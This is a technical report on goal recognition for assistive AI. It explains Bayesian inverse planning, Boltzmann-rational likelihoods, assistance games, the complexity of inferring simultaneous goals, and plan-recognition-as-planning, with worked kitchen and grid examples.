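# Goal recognition over combinatorial goal spaces for assistants that infer what people want

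## What goal recognition is and why an assistant needs it

Goal recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied it since the late 1970s. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) lists crime prevention, elderly care, educational software and traffic monitoring among its uses. A system that makes this inference is called a recognizer. An assistant also uses the inference to help the person it is watching.

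Suppose a person switches on a kettle near a household robot that could fetch a mug, a tea bag, a jar of instant coffee or a packet of pasta. Nobody has told the robot what the hot water is for, so it needs to know the person's goal to choose the right item. A *goal* is a condition or outcome that a person is acting to bring about in the present task, such as having a cup of tea. A *value* is what a person cares about across tasks, such as staying alert at work, and it explains why they adopt the goals they do.

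### The recognition problem

To reason about the kitchen, the robot needs a planning domain, which consists of a set of facts that can be true or false (the water is hot, the mug is on the counter) and a set of actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, pouring the tea requires hot water and a mug with a tea bag in it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If every action has a cost of 1, as researchers often assume, the plan with the lowest cost is the shortest.

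If the kettle is already full, making tea takes four actions: switch on the kettle, take out a mug, put a tea bag in it, and pour in the water. Instant coffee also takes four. Pasta takes five: set a pan on the hob, fill it with water, light the hob, take out the pasta, and add it to the pan.

A goal recognition problem is a tuple $\langle D, I, \mathcal{G}, O, P(G) \rangle$, where $D$ is the planning domain, $I$ is the initial state, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of candidate goals, $O$ is the sequence of observed actions, and $P(G)$ is the prior probability of each candidate, before the robot has seen anything. The solution is a probability for each goal in $\mathcal{G}$. This definition follows *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010), which includes the initial state in the domain, but lists the initial state separately, as *Goal Recognition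 over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) does. Pereira's definition also requires the true goal to be in $\mathcal{G}$, which is the closed-set assumption.

The observations may have gaps. If the robot looks away and sees only the kettle going on and, later, the pouring, the tea plan still fits, because it contains both actions in that order. But gaps leave the robot with less information. In an example from Pereira and his co-authors, someone is stacking lettered blocks into a tower that spells RED, BED or SAD. All six actions together show that the word is RED. Without the last one, in which the person puts R on top of E, the answer is no longer obvious.

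Activity recognition and plan recognition are closely related to goal recognition. Activity recognition labels what a person is doing, usually from raw data such as video or accelerometer readings. *Action Graphs for Performing Goal Recognition Design on Human-Inhabited Environments* gives the example "switching on a kettle", and a goal recognizer takes labels like this as input. Plan recognition identifies the goal and also the actions, past and future, by which the person means to reach it. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, point out that the borders between these categories shift with the level of description. For someone who wants bread, going to the bakery is an action, but it is also a goal that they pursue by leaving the house. Similarly, making the tea may be part of making breakfast. Whoever builds the recognizer has to pick a level, and the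 robot that has to fetch a mug needs to recognize the goal of making tea, not just breakfast.

### What the person knows and wants

How much a person's actions reveal about their goal depends on what the person knows about the observer and wants from it. In keyhole recognition, the person is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, and acts as they would alone. In intended recognition, the person knows they are being observed and cooperates, perhaps by holding the tea bag where the robot can see it. In obstructed recognition, the person knows they are being observed and tries to hide the goal. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) traces the keyhole and intended categories to a 1981 paper by Cohen and colleagues, and reports that the vast majority of methods are for the keyhole case.

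People often don't think about helping an assistant recognize their goals. In *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition*, Waern and Stenborg (1995) watched five people read Usenet news, hoping to infer from their clicks which articles interested them. They argue that people treat a computer as a tool, and so abandon one goal for another without considering whether the computer should know. Two actions were usually enough to tell which reading strategy someone was following, but it was much harder to tell whether the reader had found anything interesting. Several people lingered over an article because they were unsure about it, and in every such case they decided it was irrelevant. Waern and Stenborg based their recognizer's inferences on only a short window of recent actions, so that earlier actions toward goals the user might have dropped would no longer count.

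The sample was very small, but the difficulty is general. A user may be in keyhole mode for most of an hour and then tell the assistant something explicitly. The assistant can also ask questions, which Van-Horenbeke and Peer classify as direct communication.

### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational person

Given the tuple, Bayes' rule supplies the answer:

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G' \in \mathcal{G}} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

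The likelihood $P(O \mid G)$ is the probability of the observed actions if the goal is $G$, and the posterior $P(G \mid O)$ is the probability of the goal given those actions. The robot can base its prior on the person's habits, such as what they usually have at this hour. The likelihood is harder to estimate because it requires a model of how people with a given goal behave.

If people always followed a cheapest plan, the kettle would rule out pasta at once, since the five-step pasta plan does not use it. But people make false starts, and some like to boil pasta water in the kettle. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, in which cheaper actions are more probable and costlier ones remain possible:

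$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{e^{-\beta C(s,a,G)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C(s,a',G)}}$$

$C(s,a,G)$ is the lowest cost of any plan for $G$ that starts in state $s$ with action $a$. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours lower-cost actions. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the action with the lowest cost. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the same rule with long-run reward in place of negative cost, and traces it to work by Luce in 1959 and Ziebart in 2010.

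Suppose the person can begin in only two ways, by switching on the kettle or by setting the pan on the hob. For tea or coffee, the cheapest plan that starts with the kettle costs 4. Starting with the pan costs 5, because the pan is a wasted step. For pasta, starting with the pan costs 5 and starting with the kettle costs 6. With $\beta = 1$, someone who wants tea switches on the kettle with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-5}) = 0.731$, and someone who wants pasta does so with probability 0.269. Take a prior of 0.4 for tea, 0.2 for coffee and 0.4 for pasta. Once the kettle goes on, Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

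| β | Probability of kettle if tea or coffee | Probability of kettle if pasta | Tea | Coffee | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.535 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.645 | 0.323 | 0.032 |

Tea stays exactly twice as probable as coffee in every row because both goals predict the kettle equally well. Only the prior separates them, whatever the value of $\beta$. But the robot doesn't have to decide between tea and coffee yet. A mug works for either drink, and at $\beta = 1$ the robot can be 80% sure that the person will want a mug.

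Pasta's share, however, depends heavily on $\beta$. A robot that overestimates how consistent people are will treat a single slip as near proof of what the person wants. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from people's choices between pairs of outputs, describes the Boltzmann model as the standard model of human decisions. It varies $\beta$ with how reliable each judgement is likely to be, rather than fixing it once as is usual.

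*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that several independent sets of axioms lead to the Boltzmann rule, but warns against using it where some actions are near-duplicates. If the kitchen had a second, identical pan, the person would have three possible first moves. At $\beta = 1$, the probability that they start with the kettle would fall to 0.576 if they want tea and 0.155 if they want pasta. The posterior for pasta after the kettle goes on would drop from 0.197 to 0.152. This change comes from the robot counting "use a pan" twice, since nothing about the person is different. The paper proposes grouping similar actions into nests and applying the Boltzmann rule within each nest.

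### From observer to assistant

A passive observer can wait for more evidence before deciding what someone's goal is. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate their method with someone who walks across a grid by a roundabout route towards one of six destinations, A to F. Up to the third step, their recognizer rates A, B and C most likely. After the seventh it rates C and D most likely, and after the eleventh E, which is correct. The early mistakes do no harm if the recognizer is only observing, but an assistant that had set off at step three to open the door at B would have gone to the wrong place.

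An assistant that waits until it is certain of a person's goal has little left to help with, but acting on an early guess is risky. Both problems appear in a test from *MindZero* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason about other minds. A helper watches an agent that wants to join two blocks of particular colours, and the helper's score is how much sooner the agent finishes. A helper that infers the goal late can save little time, while one that commits early to a wrong goal can be penalised heavily, because it works towards the wrong thing and then has to change course.

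Recognizers also do worst early on, when they have seen few actions. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five different plans for each goal in a standard test set, showed a leading recognizer some or all of each plan, and required it to find the goal from all five. By that standard, 93% of the goals it picked were correct when it saw every action, 54% when it saw half, and 13% when it saw a tenth.

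The formal setting for the assistant's problem is the assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by the following parts:

- a set of states, and a rule for how the two players' actions change the state;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant;
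- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, and a prior over starting states and parameters;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ the assistant's;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

The parameter $\theta$ can be anything that specifies the task. In the kitchen it is "tea"; for a programming assistant it might be a set of tests that the code must pass. The person knows $\theta$ when choosing actions, while the assistant must rely on what it has seen so far. Both aim for the largest expected total reward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a conversational version in which the reward is the value of the final outcome minus a penalty for both sides' actions. Each question therefore lowers the reward, and a robot that asked about every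 spoon would score badly. Choosing the best action under these conditions is a hidden-goal decision problem, and goal recognition is only one part of it.

The assistant's own actions also change what it sees next. If the robot fetches the mug, it can't see whether the person would have taken one out, but it can see how they react. Laidlaw and his co-authors report a case from Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Their assistant had made the walls of a house too tall. When the human player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. People also adapt to the assistant. A user who has learned that the robot brings mugs may stop reaching for them, and a robot using a likelihood fitted to people working alone will then misinterpret the user's inaction.

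### From plan libraries to assistants

Helping users was an early motive for goal recognition. In *Beyond question answering*, Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) observed that people expect a question-answering system to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. Vered, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in Goal, Plan and Activity Recognition*, credit Kautz and Allen (1986) with the original definition of goal and plan recognition. Many later recognizers, probably most according to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, have relied on a plan library, a stored collection of known ways to achieve known goals. Libraries make recognition fast, but somebody has to write down every plan in advance. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planning domain, from which a planning program can build a plan for any candidate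 goal on demand. They added probabilities a year later, and Abdelwahed's group still uses the 2009 formulation. Assistance games developed separately from this work, through Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), and for years researchers tried them only on problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft assistant of 2025 has to handle more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, and people who built with its help needed significantly fewer actions than people who built alone.

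The rest of this report is about whether the inference scales and whether it is reliable. The robot could score tea, coffee and pasta one at a time, but nobody can do that with $10^{400}$ houses. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also prove a limit on the game itself. When a person and an assistant play repeatedly, guaranteeing more than about 63% of what the best joint strategy would earn is computationally intractable. Reliability is a problem because the robot's probabilities add up to one over tea, coffee and pasta, so if the person is filling a hot-water bottle, the robot will still assign 80% probability to their wanting a mug.

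## How goal spaces grow, and three costs of a large one

The robot's list of tea, coffee and pasta is short because each goal is a single item. Most household goals have parts, and the number of possible goals grows much faster than the number of parts.

### Four ways goals multiply

Someone laying the table for breakfast wants a particular set of things on it. If the cupboard holds ten items and each can be on the table or not, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible goals. In general, if a goal can be any subset of $n$ facts, there are $2^n$ possible goals. Some subsets are impossible (a cup can't be both full and empty), but excluding them seldom slows the growth much.

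The number of goals grows faster when order matters. Five blocks can be stacked into $5! = 120$ different towers, and ten into 3,628,800. Restrictions, such as counting only towers that spell words, can make the space much smaller. In Block Words, a task in which people guess what word someone is stacking, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) could still run exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of goals.

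Goals can also come in types with slots to fill. "Bring this item to this person in this room" is one type, but with 20 items, 4 people and 5 rooms it yields 400 goals, and each further slot multiplies the total. A Minecraft house has a slot for each position where a block could go, so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

Finally, people pursue several goals at once. There are 10,586,800 ways to choose three errands from those 400. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) describes a mother who watches her son search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She considers three levels of hunger and whether he wants something sweet, which makes six combinations. He might also want to see how many bars are left, to bring her one, or to pretend he didn't hear her ask him to clean his room. Each of these three possibilities doubles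 the count, bringing it to 48.

| Parts (n) | Subsets of n facts | Towers of n blocks | One goal type with n slots, ten values each | n goals at once, three values each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 100,000 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | $10^{10}$ | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $10^{20}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{9}$ |

### Computing, evidence and specification

A large goal space imposes three costs, and a technique that lowers one of them may do nothing for the others.

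A larger goal space takes more computing time because there are more candidates to test. If the robot scores candidates one at a time, at a millisecond each, the 1,024 breakfast tables take about a second. With twenty items, scoring would take about 17 minutes, and with fifty, more than 35,000 years.

A millisecond may also be an underestimate, because scoring a candidate can mean finding a plan for it. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists, in domains of the kind described above, is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. One source of the difficulty is that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. For example, moving 20 discs from one peg to another in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes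 at least 1,048,575 moves. Many ordinary planning problems are far easier.

The evidence cost is the information a recognizer needs to tell the candidates apart. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely goals, so singling out one of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits: 10 bits for 1,024 breakfast tables, and about 1,329 for $10^{400}$ houses if all were equally likely. When the prior is uneven, the average requirement is the entropy

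$$H = -\sum_{G} P(G)\,\log_2 P(G)$$

which is lower. Suppose 16 habitual breakfasts share 90% of the probability equally and the other 1,008 share the remaining 10%. The entropy is then 5.1 bits instead of 10. The saving comes at the expense of unusual mornings, since a person who wants one of the 1,008 rare breakfasts must now supply 13.3 bits to make the robot certain of it.

How long it takes to collect these bits depends on how much each action reveals. In the kitchen example with $\beta = 1$, seeing whether the person starts with the kettle or the pan yields only 0.15 bits on average, because people often start with the wrong one for their goal. With $\beta = 3$ it yields 0.70 bits. If every action were as informative as the first, identifying one of 1,024 equally likely goals would take about 65 actions at $\beta = 1$ and about 14 at $\beta = 3$. A faster computer would not reduce either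 number. An assistant needs fewer bits when several goals call for the same help, as tea and coffee both call for a mug.

The specification cost is the work of writing down the goal space and its prior. A rule such as "any subset of these ten items" describes 1,024 goals in one line, but a prior that treats every subset separately needs 1,023 probabilities (the last follows from the rest). A year of breakfasts supplies 365 observations, far too few to estimate them. Treating the items as independent reduces this to ten probabilities, but then seeing someone put out butter doesn't raise the robot's estimate that they want toast. Letting each item depend on up to two others takes at most 40 probabilities and can capture the link between butter and toast.

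A problem can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. A person playing a hard sliding-block puzzle might have one of two target positions in mind. One bit is enough to identify the target, and anybody could write both down in a minute, but working out which moves lead to which target may take a great deal of computing. Breakfast with independent items is the opposite case. If each item the person fetches bears only on whether they want that item, the robot can update twenty separate probabilities instead of one for each of a million combinations, but it still needs up to 20 bits of evidence.

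### Where the computing becomes hard

The breakfast example is easy to compute because its parts don't interact. Researchers use complexity theory to study whether any method could avoid the enumeration in every case. They usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

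The robot's inference about the kettle is an example of Bayesian inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this kind of inference in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand each other. Their models allow for a single fixed goal, a goal that changes over time, or a series of subgoals that serve a larger one. Blokpoel showed that all of these are tractable. Tractability becomes a problem when the person can have several goals at the same time.

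Blokpoel's proof translates a standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, into goal recognition. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining up to three conditions with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false". Solving it means determining whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. In the translation, each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause becomes an action that the person takes exactly when the clause is true. The observer sees the person take every action. A combination of goals fits these observations only if it satisfies the whole formula, so a recognizer that always found the most probable combination in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. In Blokpoel's illustration, with five goals and two clauses, 24 of the 32 combinations fit and finding one is easy. With hundreds of goals and clauses,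 no known method is fast on every formula.

The model assumes that the probability of each action given the goals is known, so this hardness comes from how goals combine. Any difficulty in planning adds to it.

### Which quantities have to be small

A problem can be NP-hard in general and still be easy when its inputs have the right structure. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) gives the example of a salesperson looking for a short route through many cities. If the cities all lie on a circle, the problem is almost trivial, and it stays fairly easy if only a few lie inside the circle. Formally, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter $k$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\,n^c$, where $n$ is the input size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast. When $k = 5$ and $n =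 1{,}000$, an algorithm that takes $2^k n^2$ steps needs 32 million of them, which a modern computer can do quickly, while one that takes $2^n$ steps would never finish.

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, applied this analysis to goal recognition with five parameters: the number of observed actions, the number of options for each action, the number of goals a person may have at once, the number of values each goal can take, and $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the best answer. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results:

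| What is small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, options per action, and goals at once | No |
| Observed actions, options per action, and values per goal | No |
| Goals at once, and values per goal | Yes |
| $1-p$, and values per goal | Yes |

When there are few goals and few values per goal, the combinations are few enough to list. For example, three goals with four values each make 64 combinations. Limiting only the number of goals isn't enough, since three goals with a thousand values each make a billion. An earlier supplement to *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, found that either a small number of goals or a small $1-p$ was enough by itself, but its proofs assumed a bounded number of values.

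A small $1-p$ helps because it lets a search discard possibilities early. In the candy bar example, Blokpoel gives a probability of 0.6 to the combination of little hunger and a wish for something sweet. The total probabilities for big, medium and little hunger are 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6. A search for a combination with a probability above one half can therefore drop big and medium hunger before it considers sweetness. The distribution has an entropy of 1.4 bits, compared with 2.6 if all six combinations were equally likely.

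More observations don't by themselves make the computation tractable. Blokpoel proved that the problem remains hard whether the observer sees very few actions or very many. Extra observations help only if they make one combination of goals stand out, and a long record of ambiguous behaviour may not do that.

Even a clear signal can be hard to interpret if the person sending it is busy with other things. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) studied a receiver who has to work out what a sender means to convey while the sender also pursues practical goals. Low ambiguity about the message was not enough to make the inference tractable, because the receiver has to judge the message against every combination of practical goals the sender might have, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The inference became tractable when the sender had few practical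 goals and the message either was unambiguous or contained few communicative goals. For a household robot, a person who points at a cupboard while cooking, tidying and minding a child may therefore be harder to understand than one who stops to point.

### Why approximation is not a general escape

Finding a roughly right answer can be just as hard as finding the exact one, as Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. For Bayesian networks in general, finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability is at least $q$, for any $q$ between 0 and 1.

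The meaning of "roughly right" also matters. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish an answer that is nearly as probable as the best one, an answer that resembles the best one, and an answer that is very likely to be the best one. For the breakfast robot, a table that is nearly as probable as the best one might have none of the right items, while a table that resembles the best one might have nine of the ten items right and still be very improbable. A robot that fetches items one by one would usually do better with the table that resembles the best one.

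Kwisthout and van Rooij also give a case where approximation does help. The task is to find the explanation that is best for the largest number of possible settings of some unobserved variables. Their algorithm samples settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. It is fast and rarely wrong when each variable has few values, the unobserved variables seldom change the answer, and the network has small treewidth, which roughly means that its connections stay local. Exact computation is intractable even under these conditions. So approximation can be necessary, but like exact methods, it needs the problem to have structure.

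One well-known result about treewidth no longer has a valid proof. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) showed that no algorithm could handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ time, as Aaronson (2026) reports. That is still far more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The NP-hardness of goal inference never depended on the hypothesis, and small treewidth is still sufficient for fast inference.

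### What this implies for everyday tasks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every exact recognizer for simultaneous goals will be slow on some inputs, but those inputs may never arise in a kitchen. Ten yes-or-no goals make only 1,024 combinations, however they interact. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but attribute this to the inputs people try them on. Success on those inputs is weak evidence about larger ones, or ones whose goals interact more. Anyone who claims a recognizer will scale should be able to name the structure it relies on and show that real tasks have it.

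People do recognize each other's goals quickly, which suggests that everyday situations often have such structure. Blokpoel predicts that people will become slow or inaccurate when the person they are watching has many goals at once and no combination stands out. Zeppi and Blokpoel ask whether shared culture could supply the structure, since imitation, teaching and social norms make behaviour more uniform. They found no known cultural process that keeps the number of values per goal small, although every tractable case they list requires that number to be small. The designer of an assistant can impose a limit, for example by letting the robot consider 20 items instead of 20,000. This makes the computation manageable, but if a person wants anything else, their goal is outside the hypothesis space.

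## Recognition as planning

After choosing a list of candidate goals, a designer still has to give the recognizer a likelihood for each one. In the kitchen example, this required finding the lowest plan cost for each of tea, coffee and pasta, which is easy to do by hand for three short plans. Ramírez and Geffner compute these costs with a planner, a program that searches for a plan for any given goal. The probabilistic version of their method, from 2010, is still in use. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) computes the costs of two optimal plans for every candidate goal, much as they did.

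The method suits goals with several parts. "Tea and toast" is the goal in which both facts hold, and the planner looks for one plan that achieves both, sharing steps where it can. A plan library might contain one plan for tea and another for toast, but Ramírez and Geffner point out that it isn't clear in general how to combine them.

### Keeping the goals that a cheapest plan would explain

The 2009 version assumes a perfectly rational person, who always follows a lowest-cost plan. A goal stays on the list if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the order they happened. To check this, the recognizer compares the lowest cost of any plan for the goal with the lowest cost of any plan for the goal that includes those actions in that order, and keeps the goal if the two are equal.

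Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with six lettered blocks in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. Someone is rebuilding it to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. The observer sees them lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The shortest plans for YEAR and YEAST take 14 actions, and none of them includes picking T up from the table. YEAR doesn't use T, and in YEAST it is the bottom block, so it can stay where the person first puts it down. In TRAY it goes on top, so the person has to put it somewhere while building the rest, and using the table adds no actions. Only TRAY has a shortest plan that includes all three observed actions, so it is the only goal left.

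This test is so strict that one wasted step can eliminate the true goal, and it does not rank the goals that remain.

### Turning two costs into a likelihood

The 2010 version replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. Let $c(G,O)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal $G$ that contains the observed actions in order, and $c(G,\bar{O})$ the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them is

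$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})$$

Applying the Boltzmann model to these two plans gives the odds that a person with goal $G$ would produce the observations:

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\Delta(G,O)}$$

The two probabilities add up to one, so

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta(G,O)}}$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the observed actions are a detour on the way to $G$, and the likelihood is below one half. If $\Delta$ is zero, the likelihood is exactly one half. If $\Delta$ is negative, avoiding the observed actions would be the detour, and the likelihood is above one half. When every plan for $G$ contains the observed actions, avoiding them has infinite cost and the likelihood is 1.

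If the kettle in the kitchen example is the only way to heat water for a drink, every plan for tea or coffee includes switching it on, so both goals have a likelihood of 1. Pasta costs 6 with the kettle and 5 without it, so with $\beta = 1$ its likelihood is $1/(1+e) = 0.269$. With the earlier priors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the posterior for pasta is 0.152. The calculation based on the person's first move gave a higher posterior, 0.197, because a tea drinker might reach for the pan first by mistake. Here the likelihood concerns the whole plan, and a tea drinker has to switch on the kettle at some point.

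Comparing against the cheapest plan that avoids the observations can separate goals that tie when compared against the cheapest plan overall. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, illustrate this with an example adapted from Ramírez and Geffner. A person on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically. One possible destination, M, is ten cells straight ahead. The other two, L and R, are in the far corners, 15 steps away. The person walks straight ahead through a cell that lies on a cheapest route to each destination, so all three tie when compared against the cheapest plans overall. But someone going to L or R could have avoided that cell without taking extra steps, while someone going to M would have needed 12 steps instead of 10. So $\Delta$ is $-2$ for M and 0 for the others. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, M gets a posterior of 0.47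 and L and R get 0.27 each.

Masters and Sardina prove that the two comparisons differ only when every lowest-cost plan for a goal contains the observations. Otherwise, some lowest-cost plan avoids them, so requiring a plan to avoid them doesn't raise the minimum cost. The recognizer can therefore use the overall minimum cost, which doesn't depend on what the person does. It can compute this once per goal in advance, and afterwards needs one planner run per goal instead of two.

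### How an unmodified planner finds both costs

Planners have no input for observations, so Ramírez and Geffner write the observations into the planning domain. Suppose the robot sees the kettle go on and later, after a gap, sees the person pour the water. The rewriting has four steps:

1. Add two facts, both false at the start: K, meaning that the kettle has gone on, and W, meaning that pouring has followed the kettle.
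2. Give "switch on the kettle" an extra effect, which makes K true.
3. Give "pour in the water" a conditional effect: if K is already true, W becomes true.
4. Run the planner on the goal "tea and W" to get $c(\text{tea},O)$, and on the goal "tea and not W" to get $c(\text{tea},\bar{O})$.

A longer sequence works the same way, with one new fact for each observed action and a condition that links it to the previous action. If the robot observes the same action twice, the second occurrence becomes a copy with a different name. The new facts don't change the cost of any action or when a person can take it, so all the original plans remain available at their original costs. A plan makes W false if it breaks the sequence at any point, even if it includes actions the robot saw.

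The 2009 version used a different rewriting and needed changes to the planner's code. With the 2010 version, anyone can swap in a better planner when one appears. But recognition by this route is still PSPACE-hard, like planning itself (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*).

### The Noisy Walk at step six

In Ramírez and Geffner's Noisy Walk example, a person takes a roundabout route on an 11 × 11 grid, starting in the middle of the bottom row. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost $\sqrt{2}$. The complete walk doesn't fit a shortest route to any of the six destinations, so the 2009 test would reject all of them, including the correct one.

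After six moves, the cheapest route to A that includes the observed moves has seven straight moves and three diagonal ones. The cheapest route that doesn't include them has one straight move and five diagonals. Therefore

$$\Delta(A,O) = (7 + 3\sqrt{2}) - (1 + 5\sqrt{2}) = 6 - 2\sqrt{2} \approx 3.17$$

For C the difference is only $2(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 0.83$. With $\beta = 1$ the likelihoods are

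$$P(O \mid A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{3.17}} \approx 0.040 \qquad P(O \mid C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.83}} \approx 0.304$$

If the priors are equal, the posterior odds are the ratio of these likelihoods, about 7.6 to 1 in favour of C. Both likelihoods are below one half because the walk is a detour for either destination, but the detour is much smaller for C. (Dividing $e^{-0.83}$ by $e^{-3.17}$ gives 10.4, which is not the right answer. Each of those terms compares complying with not complying for a single goal, and only becomes a likelihood after the conversion above.)

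The odds depend heavily on $\beta$. They are 2.3 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 1,000 to 1 at $\beta = 3$. The person is walking to E, so a high $\beta$ would strongly favor one wrong answer over another.

### Examples that break the assumptions

The model assumes that each action always has the effects listed in the domain. Suppose the hob's igniter often fails, and the person presses it three times. After one press, the likelihood is 1 for pasta, which needs the hob, and 0.269 for tea, which doesn't, so the evidence favours pasta by 3.7 to 1. After three presses, the recognizer counts two of them as wasted for pasta and all three as wasted for tea. The likelihoods fall to 0.119 and 0.047, and the ratio to 2.5 to 1, so the evidence for pasta weakens as the person keeps trying to light the hob. A Markov decision process is a better model because it allows an action to have several outcomes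 with different probabilities. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) describes how researchers have extended recognition in this way, by solving one such process per goal instead of classical planning problems.

The model also assumes that the person and the observer both know the initial state completely. Suppose the pasta is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right one, but the person has forgotten and opens the left cupboard to look for tea. The robot treats this as a necessary step towards pasta and a wasted one towards tea, so it again favours pasta by 3.7 to 1, because the model doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the observer attribute beliefs to the person as well as plans and goals.

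The approach also assumes that people prefer efficient plans, as measured by the observer's cost function. Masters and Sardina describe a traveller from Melbourne who might be going to Sydney or Adelaide and is seen at Lakes Entrance, on the coast to the east. A cost-based recognizer correctly picks Sydney. But it will predict that the next stop is a town on the quickest road from there, such as Bombala, although someone taking the scenic route is more likely to continue along the coast to Eden. An assistant has to help with the next step, so inferring the correct goal may not be enough if it gets the plan wrong.

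Masters and Sardina also show that their shortcut formula can rank the destinations from only a person's starting point and current position. The distance already walked adds the same amount to the total route length for every destination, so it cancels out. Someone who has zigzagged past half the gates in an airport gets the same ranking as someone who walked directly to the same spot. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019), they adjust the recognizer's confidence when a person seems less rational than expected.

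The least obvious assumption is that a single plan accounts for most of the likelihood. A person with a given goal may have many good plans, and the full likelihood is a sum over all of them. Ramírez and Geffner keep only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not. In their example, a goal has four plans of equal cost, and one of them contains the observations. If people choose among the four at random, the likelihood is 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5.

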